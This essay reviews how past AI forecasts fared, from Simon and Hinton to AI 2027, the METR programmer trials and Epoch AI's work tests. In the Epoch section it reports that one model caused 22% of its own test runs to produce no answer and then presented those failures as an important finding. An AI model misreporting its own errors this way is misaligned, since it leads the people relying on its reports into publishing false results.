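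This calculation can also make AI look worse than it is. If the system detects and corrects nine in ten of its mistakes, its per-step success rate rises from 95% to 99.5%, even though it makes as many mistakes as before. Errors may also cluster. If they all occur in the accounts of the same few unusual companies, the system could get 95% of accounts completely right. A system with a per-step success rate of 95% could therefore complete anywhere from 36% to 95% of whole jobs correctly, and the forecaster has to test whole jobs to find the actual figure.

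Toloka, which sells data and testing services for AI, measures reliability by running each business task five times and counting it as solved only if all five runs succeed. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* gives the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, a score of 57.8%. If all the tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, the model would succeed on about 90% of single runs, so a buyer who tried each task once might think it much more dependable than it is.

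### Simon's ten years and Dreyfus's objection

Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 claims made since 1950 that had failed by August 2026. Only two were too pessimistic. This doesn't prove that optimists are wrong more often, because the list includes only misses, and a skeptic who says "never" has no deadline to miss. But the recent misses cluster in driverless cars, AI agents, automated programming, lost jobs and AGI, whereas the forecasting panels that expected too little of AI were mostly answering questions about tests.

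Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, made some of the earliest claims. He had good reason for optimism, because he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a famous work on the foundations of mathematics. In November 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs.

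None of this had happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, so the chess prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. They could not by 1985, and they still cannot.

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that researchers had solved simple problems quickly and then assumed that the same approach would lead to solutions for harder ones. He thought people cope with everyday situations by tolerating ambiguity and seeing what matters, which a program that searches through possibilities could not do. Proving theorems from a textbook required neither skill, because the goal and the rules were already exact.

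Dreyfus was right that Simon could infer little about the whole job from early success, but he also underestimated the machines. He had said the chess programs of the day could not play even amateur chess, and in 1967 one called Mac Hack beat him. Keenable counts his view of chess as one of the two predictions that were too pessimistic.

### Hinton on radiologists

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

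If Hinton meant only reading images, his forecast was partly right. McKinney and colleagues reported in Nature in 2020 that a Google system had outperformed all six radiologists it was compared with at reading mammograms. But hospitals didn't need fewer radiologists. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark, to more than 400. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had been thinking only of image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

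Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and choose and supervise scans. Deena Mousa's 2025 article *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work without taking any of their time, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many patients. That would be a large gain, but it would not eliminate the job, and demand for scans could absorb the extra capacity. Advising students well required knowing about the rest of a radiologist's work as well as the mammogram result.

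### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest series of missed dates. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, has six predictions on Keenable's list, including a coast-to-coast drive without human help by the end of 2017 and a million robotaxis by 2020. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021 and that private car ownership would be almost over by 2025.

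By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. So someone who said in 2016 that computers would never drive safely through a city was also wrong.

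But on November 11 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused freeway rides across the country. A good average safety record wasn't enough, because regulators also cared about how the cars behaved in an unusual situation.

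A demonstration reveals very little about rare situations. Suppose a confusing road closure comes up once in every million miles. A car on a 3,000-mile drive across the United States has about a 0.3% chance of meeting one, so it could complete the trip perfectly without anyone learning how it would respond. A fleet that drove 270 million miles would meet about 270. The makers of driverless cars needed years of driving to find problems that a single trip would almost certainly miss.

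### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and might write essentially all of it in twelve. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, judged late that year that the first prediction had not come true, though the situation was somewhat complicated. According to Keenable, later estimates put the AI-written share of code at major companies at around 25% to 30%.

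The forecast did come true at Amodei's own company. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. That was 18 months after the forecast and a year after the end of the range he gave. The pace ratio was 0.33 if Claude first reached 90% that month, and higher if it did so earlier in 2026.

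Amodei didn't clearly limit his claim to Anthropic, so its scope matters as well as its timing. A company that makes a programming model, employs experts in using it and pays little for extra use should reach 90% long before a bank or a hospital does. There is little evidence about programming in general. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That is far below 90%, but it leaves out other AI tools and most private code, so it doesn't establish how much code AI writes overall.

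Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would be a poor guide to how much faster programmers work. In late 2025 Claude probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, yet Redwood Research reports that the staff estimated their speed-up at only 20% to 40%. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same task, or make small tools that nobody would otherwise have made.

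In a July note, METR (2026) examined an eightfold rise in the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors produced. The simplest version of its model is

U = M^β

where *M* is the rise in code output, *U* is how many times more productive the researcher becomes overall, and β is the share of working time that coding took up before. If that share was 30%, an invented figure, an eightfold rise in code makes the researcher about 1.9 times as productive. METR's full model also allows for how easily extra code can replace other work. For an eightfold rise this hardly matters, and trying a wide range of assumptions gives results between about 1.8 and 1.9.

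Redwood Research was also skeptical of Anthropic's larger forecast, that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027, and put the chance at about 6%. That forecast is still unresolved, but one of Redwood's arguments now looks weaker. It relied on a trend that implied a 50% time horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, and by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

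### METR's trial with programmers

Earlier experiments, often using artificial tasks, had found that AI made programmers much faster. In one, programmers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with AI, but the models' training data probably contained many examples of such servers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied real work. Sixteen programmers, who had contributed to large public software projects for an average of five years, listed 246 jobs they already wanted to do, such as fixing bugs. They estimated how long each would take with and without AI, and a virtual coin toss then decided whether they could use it. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and models that Anthropic had released in 2024 and early 2025.

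| Who estimated the effect | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, beforehand | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, beforehand | 38% less |
| The programmers, beforehand | 24% less |
| The programmers, afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the programmers still believed afterwards that it had taken 80. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from every forecast.

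Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of those were specific to the setting, where experts worked on code they knew very well in projects with high standards. Even code that ran had to satisfy another developer, which automatically scored tests don't require. Becker and colleagues warned that their result did not show that AI was useless for other work, or that later models would fail to speed up the same developers.

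Skeptics who in 2026 still cited the slowdown ignored that warning. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial, begun in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new participants took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

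METR thinks these results understate the benefit, because the programmers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made their hours hard to count. METR concluded that AI had probably become more helpful since early 2025, but that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much.

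Saving time isn't the same as creating value, either. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring and asked how much more value they created with AI. A researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an interactive display of her data that would have taken days by hand, but she has saved those days only if she would have built the display anyway.

### The pace of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depends heavily on AI making AI researchers faster, and it contains enough dated figures to check. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) calculated a pace ratio for each figure, averaged the ratios within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then averaged the categories. The result was between 0.58 and 0.66 depending on the method, summarized as roughly 0.65. Averaging the 15 predictions directly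 would have given 0.75, but seven of them were about computing power, which would have given that topic almost half the weight.

| Measure | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
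| Speed-up of AI research from AI, late 2025 | Well above the early-2025 level | About what the authors had assumed for early 2025 |

Time horizons were on schedule or late depending on which AI 2027 forecast is used. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. AI 2027's written descriptions were more accurate than its numbers. It was largely right that AI agents for everyday errands would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice, and that companies would find programming agents worth paying for.

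The speed-up of research lagged most, partly because the starting point was wrong. AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because the scenario came out before METR's first trial. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI makes researchers 1.3 times as fast today and predicts 1.5 in a year. If the true figures turn out to be 1.1 and 1.3, the speed-up has grown by the predicted amount, but measured from her original estimate it hasn't grown at all. According to a reply at Second Thoughts, the very low grade for this measure likewise came mostly from a changed view of the speed-up's level, not its rate of growth.

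In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9, with 0.75 as a working figure. The update also dropped the predictions about benchmark scores in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025. SWE-bench Verified had been far behind the mid-2025 predictions. Because the two averages cover different questions, the rise from 0.65 to 0.75 doesn't by itself show that progress sped up, though it may have. Research had still accelerated less than predicted. Public concern about AI was also behind, and the authors call this their biggest error. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of that.

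The revised forecast uses the ratio to move the scenario's dates. A leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI by mid-2027 at a ratio of 0.75, or by early 2028 at 0.6. This assumes that the measures running late will slip only in proportion to the ratio. But the scenario speeds up in 2027 because AI does the research, so a lag in AI's contribution to research matters more than a lag in company valuations, and an average doesn't show this difference.

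Nobody knows the current speed-up precisely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that Anthropic's staff put their average gain in coding at about fourfold in April 2026, up from 1.25-fold seven months earlier. Its co-author Daniel Kokotajlo used an estimate of twofold. The programmers in METR's first trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff did the same, their actual gain was about 2.7-fold.

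FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the original forecasts, was more cautious. It expected AI to surpass the best programmers at AI companies only in 2032, because of research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention. During 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later, toward that view. Then time horizons began doubling every four months, and by April 2026 the two had moved their dates earlier by about a year and a half. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the company's date only one year earlier, to 2031, and still considered the obstacles real.

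### Cotra's ten tasks

Ajeya Cotra chose ten concrete tasks in January 2026, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. In August she reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a good deal of help from two AI models.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status on August 13 | Harder task (20%) | Status on August 13 |
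|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done in spirit |
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Play Slay the Spire 2 like a top player with 50 hours' practice | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour one | Not done |
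| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not done |
| Planning events | Organize a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |

If Cotra's probabilities were right, about five of the ten should come true by the end of December. By mid-August, three had come true or probably had, and a fourth arguably had. She estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

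Mathematics was well ahead, with several systems getting a perfect score at the Olympiad. After the summer's new results, the only doubt about the journal paper came from some readers who thought AI couldn't explain its work well enough to write one alone. AI has since improved at games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models now win more than 90% of Slay the Spire games at the basic difficulty, after struggling to win six months earlier.

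Cotra found the birthday party puzzling because AI seemed able to do every part of it, such as writing an invitation, keeping a guest list and ordering a cake. Perhaps an agent could already manage the whole party, but only with more preparation and expense than a party is worth. Planning a wedding takes months of dealing with people who change their minds, and a bad mistake may be impossible to undo. Cotra thinks weak reliability and judgment would matter a lot there. A computer can check a proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but a wedding can't be repeated until it goes well.

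She had also picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work. AI may therefore not be as far ahead of schedule on whole jobs as it is on these ten tasks.

### Work an employer would accept

Researchers at Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles, and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to AI. The two best models averaged 65% in the October results (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

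AI that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the work, because it may have met the easier requirements first. Models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments. In one trial run, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on text length so low that 22% of the attempts produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An employee could still use the draft, but would publish a false result if they didn't catch the mistake.

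In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the contractor level at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to stick with their first attempt and to prefer their own work to better work by people.

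The test can also hide progress. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got the chart right the first time, and the staff now partly automate that work. If the researchers keep removing tasks that AI has learned to do, the score will stay below 100% however much work AI takes over. The standards of one small organization also may not match those of other employers.

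Tests on other kinds of work also show low rates of complete success. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built 91 tasks from the emails, meeting notes and data of projects lasting several weeks. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model tested, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks.

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* says the rise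 took eight months. Optimists who expected AI to replace most freelancers by now were wrong. But the increase is about 2.0 in log-odds, nearly as large as the unexpected jump in hacking scores in 2025, so skeptics shouldn't expect the rate to stay low. Better software around the models accounts for some of the gain.

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, defines AGI in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He says Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with gaps that are harder to describe than the simple errors of earlier models. But he points out that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

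### The revenue forecast

Although AI seldom finishes a whole job, its makers earned far more in 2025 than even the optimistic respondents to AI Digest's survey expected. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of the year was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the questionnaire, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from the correct starting point would have given about $22 billion. Actual growth was about 4.8-fold, so the outdated figure and the underestimated growth contributed about equally to the miss. Some respondents may also have confused annualized revenue with the total for the year, but only two of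 the 33 who explained their reasoning clearly did so.

Epoch AI quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines expect. Revenue is the main evidence against this view. A comparison with the forecasts in *AI 2027* also counts against it, since revenue was slightly ahead of its forecast while most other measures were behind.

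Customers can gain from an AI that gets most whole jobs wrong, provided its work is quick to check. Suppose an accountant needs eight hours to prepare a small company's accounts. Checking an AI draft takes her two hours, and correcting a faulty one takes another six. If 36% of drafts are right, she spends 2 + 0.64 × 6 hours on average, or about 5.8. That saves her more than a quarter of her time, which is worth paying for, even though nearly two in three drafts are wrong. If checking took five hours instead of two, the average would be 8.8 hours, and she would be faster without the AI.

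Revenue forecasts therefore depend on how many people find AI worth paying for as a helper, while job forecasts depend on when people can stop checking its work. In 2028 the owner of the small company may well be paying for AI bookkeeping while her accountant still corrects one set of accounts in five, and the forecaster's question would then resolve no.

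## Vague wording, changed definitions and self-graded records

Whether a forecast comes true can depend on how one word is defined. Suppose a forecaster predicts that an accountant will correct no more than one in ten sets of accounts prepared by an AI. The accountant then changes 20 sets out of 100, fixing wrong figures in eight and only rewording a note in the other 12. The forecast fails if any change counts as a correction, but comes true if only fixing wrong figures counts.

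### Every task or every occupation

Some of the most widely quoted dates in AI forecasting depend on wording to a similar degree. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes two questions about when machines will outperform people at everything. One is about "high-level machine intelligence," a term AI Digest's survey also used, and covers every task. The other, about "full automation of labor," asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore how soon anyone would adopt it.

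| Question | Answers in 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% chance in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The two dates should be about the same, but the date for occupations is 69 years later. Researchers also gave dates far apart in the first survey, held in 2016. They put full automation of occupations 122 years away and automation of every task about 45 years away, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

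Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions produced such different dates. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. That may have drawn their attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without a major disruption. Both differences would make the date for occupations later than the date for tasks, though it is hard to believe that they explain the whole 69-year gap.

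In the same survey, Grace and colleagues tested the effect of wording by asking a random half of respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the raw answers. For every task, the median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance within 20 years. In the second group, the median chance was only 30% within 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Because the groups were random, the wording must have caused most of that difference.

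So 2047 is the answer to one version of the question, averaged over two ways of asking it. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for either milestone. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the later date for occupations. He advises against quoting any single median. When he combined the two questions, the result was a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103, and he suggests quoting the first and last of these. The combined result depends on giving both questions equal weight, a choice in which he had only moderate confidence. Averages also don't show how widely researchers disagree. The middle half of them gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

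Comparing one survey with another is harder still, because surveys define the same label differently. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), HLMI meant machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses it for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task. An AI that could do everything except fix a leaking pipe might meet both definitions, but not the one Grace and colleagues used.

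Vague wording doesn't explain every error in these surveys. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. They therefore expected both mathematical achievements after 2043, but AI managed them in 2026. Researchers have done better on narrow, clearly described tasks. A later tally of the 2016 survey found that ten such milestones had been reached by the time of the tally, compared with the nine respondents had expected. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

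### A share of votes is not a probability

In the first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in 2025, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, and the report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

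An expected share of votes can be very different from a probability. Suppose Ada and Ben are on the panel and hold the views below.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of rapid progress | 10% | 30% |
| Share who will choose "rapid" if it happens | 80% | 60% |
| Share who will choose "rapid" if it doesn't | 15% | 5% |
| Expected share | 21.5% | 21.5% |

Ada thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and she gives the outcome an 80% chance with rapid progress and 15% without it. Her overall probability is therefore 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%. Ben thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and he gives the outcome a 60% chance with it and 5% without it, so his overall probability is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5%, which is also 21.5%. The organizers scored answers by their squared error, so each gets the best expected score by answering 21.5%. Nobody can tell from that answer how likely Ada or Ben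 thinks rapid progress is.

Two readers pointed this out in November 2025, and the organizers corrected the report within weeks. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) follows the corrected version, in which the average expert expects 23% of the panel to pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. The correction changed the report's description, but the answers had already been collected. The question ran to more than three pages, mostly about the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster said he had given his own probability by mistake. If others did the same, the 23% is an average of answers to two different questions.

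The organizers chose this odd design because no measurement will show whether progress by 2030 was "rapid," and a vote at least gives them a number for scoring the forecasts. They also argued that the panel's main findings didn't depend on this question, which was one of 18. That is fair, but people like to quote a single figure about the speed of AI progress, so this one was always likely to be repeated more than the rest.

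Another complaint was that panelists had no option below "slow." In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought this was far too ambitious for a minimum, while some panelists thought AI had already reached it. Someone who expected almost no progress would still have to treat "slow" as the closest match. The organizers agreed to say "best matching" when they reported the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports its own result in similar words, with economists giving a 47% probability that a moderate scenario "would most closely match the world in 2030."

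The panel's AGI question in the spring of 2026 did ask for a probability, though still one about the outcome of a vote. The Forecasting Research Institute's post also defines AGI inconsistently. The main text sets the standard at 90th-percentile professionals, while a footnote sets it at beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The second standard requires more skill but allows more exceptions.

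### Changing the definition afterwards

Definitions also change after a forecast, and both skeptics and optimists benefit. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov in February 1996, the year before it won a match, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought but now realized it didn't. People who work on AI have complained for decades that whatever a machine learns to do stops counting as intelligence.

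Hofstadter did have a good reason to change his mind. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was evidence that a machine can play brilliantly without general intelligence. But his forecast was still wrong, even though he understood thought better by 1996.

Optimists more often keep the name of a milestone and lower the standard. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about 50 years a computer would be able to pass for a person in at least 30% of five-minute typed conversations. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had convinced 33% of the judges. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, so judges could attribute its ignorance and strange replies to his age and limited English. The organizers could fairly say that the 30% and the five minutes were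 Turing's own figures, but few people who read that a machine had passed the test would have pictured a program that relied on a persona to excuse its mistakes.

Some changes of definition are improvements. When Epoch AI removed faulty problems from FrontierMath, the benchmark's scores became more meaningful. But someone who wants to rescue a forecast can always find a respectable reason to redefine it. One check is whether the same person would have made the change if the result had gone the other way. It is simpler to settle the old forecast under the old definition and use the new definition only for new forecasts. If the forecaster decides in 2027 that rewording a note shouldn't count as correcting the accounts, she may well be right, but her original question still needs an answer under the old definition.

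### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

Forecasters who grade themselves decide what their own words meant after they know what happened. Gary Marcus made seven short predictions about AI in 2024 and claimed all seven were correct. At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote a critique. Habryka wrote the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two looked more accurate afterwards.

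| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's grade | Habryka's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20, judging by training compute |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Price competition was fierce |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | 0.8 | Mostly true, but the same companies stayed in the lead |
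| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Clearly true |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest for any technology |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and others made enormous profits |

The grades add up to 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought a reader could reasonably reach 4, but that 5 would be very hard to justify.

Marcus called the critique uncharitable and was most annoyed about GPT-5. He had a point, because in January 2024 a prediction market gave a 76% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before 2025, and Marcus correctly predicted that it wouldn't. His broader prediction of no massive advance also came true if the "no GPT-5" he put in brackets defines what he meant. If it is only an example, he has to account for o1 and o3, the reasoning models that OpenAI released or announced that year. He also objected that a company trying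 out AI hasn't adopted it, and several other readers agreed.

Some of the trouble comes from Habryka's method. "Price wars" has an obvious opposite, but "modest" doesn't, so the grader has to choose one. Habryka chose adoption "very close to zero, or among the most rapid," which leaves a wide middle range in which Marcus would have been right. He then judged that adoption had been among the most rapid, which others disputed. The method also gives safe predictions as much credit as risky ones. The prediction that hallucinations would not be cured in 2024 earned a full point, though hardly anyone expected a cure, while the prediction that beat the market earned nothing.

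Still, giving Marcus the whole point for GPT-5 raises his total only to 4.25. In the larger dataset of his claims, which two language models graded, he was also marked right more often than wrong, but far from always.

### Kurzweil's 86%

Marcus and Habryka disagreed about three or four predictions, but grades for the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil differ far more. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions and rated 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, or 86% in total. Admirers have quoted that figure ever since. Luu checked the same predictions in 2022 and put their accuracy at 7%.

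With grades of 86% and 7%, the two men must have disagreed on at least 79% of the predictions. The category "essentially correct" can't explain the gap, because Kurzweil's figure is still 78% without it. They must have had very different standards for counting a prediction as true. A prediction that people will commonly use some device, for example, could count as true once the device is on sale or only once most people own one.

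Luu isn't a neutral judge either. He thinks anyone who knows the subject can see that Kurzweil's reasoning is unsound, so being an outsider doesn't make his 7% figure reliable. But some of Kurzweil's forecasts are easy to judge. According to Luu, Kurzweil predicted in 2001 that human lifespans would be unbounded by 2011. Luu also says that futurists count themselves as right when a quarter of the things they predicted have happened, even if those took two to twenty times as long as they said.

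### The State of AI Report's record

Self-grading can be much more honest than that. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. It never edits the original wording and gives a reason for every verdict. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. A partial got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as the size of an event or the company involved.

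| Treatment of partials | All 69 predictions | The ten from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 20% |
| As half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% |

The authors publish the first two figures for the whole record and warn readers to be suspicious of partials. Half of the 2025 predictions, for example, were partials, so the year was either the worst on record or one of the better ones, depending on how partials are counted.

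They are also strict about deadlines. In 2023 they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. A year later nobody had, so they marked the prediction a miss, and they kept it as a miss when it later came true. Kurzweil's admirers would count it as a hit under their rule. Most of the misses were like this one, in that they predicted the right direction but got the date wrong.

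It is impossible to tell from the record how good these forecasters are, because their predictions have no probabilities. They argue that a coin toss is the wrong comparison, since most of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as a particular merger falling through. Their score of 48% is impressive if those events typically had a 25% chance, but poor if they had a 60% chance. The differences between subjects are also hard to interpret. As of July 2026, the forecasters scored 75% on industry and only 38% on geopolitics and on investment, but the last two categories had four predictions each, so a single verdict could move either score by 25 points.

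### Rewards for confident claims

Few public figures lose anything by making vague predictions with certainty. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters who exaggerate to sound decisive can expect a worse score. A columnist whom nobody scores faces no such penalty, and gets more readers by sounding decisive. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks the effect reinforces itself. People who take a provocative position get attention, which encourages them to take a stronger one, and eventually the opinion is "an identity, a personal brand" that they can't easily change.

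Predictions can be both confident and vague. In a November 2024 talk about technology companies, Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company." Meta's revenue grew by 22% in 2024, 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu counts the claim as wrong, but he notes that a defender could say Meta is still dying and just hasn't died yet. Zitron gave no date and didn't say what financial results would show that Meta was dying.

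Executives have an incentive to make bold predictions, since a company that expects to build AGI soon can raise money and hire more easily. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who was then running an AI company, wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. He gave no numerical probability and no test, so a supporter can cite AI's results in mathematics in 2026 to argue that he was a few months early, and a critic can cite any office job to argue that he was wrong.

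The errors can't all be put down to motives such as skeptics wanting an audience or optimists wanting investment. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament had incentives to be accurate and still badly underestimated AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel also found no sign that industry staff expect faster progress than academics or policy researchers. Of 408 comparisons between groups of experts, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. But few of those industry staff run companies, so this is weak evidence of what chief executives expect.

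People also don't give up a failed prediction as soon as it stops benefiting them. In 1971 the biologist Paul Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. When it did, he replied that England was having "all kinds of problems, just like everybody else." In 2015, almost half a century after he first predicted mass famine, he said his language would be even more apocalyptic now. He may have enjoyed the attention or simply believed what he said. His critics can't tell which, but they don't need to know his motive to see that his prediction about England was wrong.

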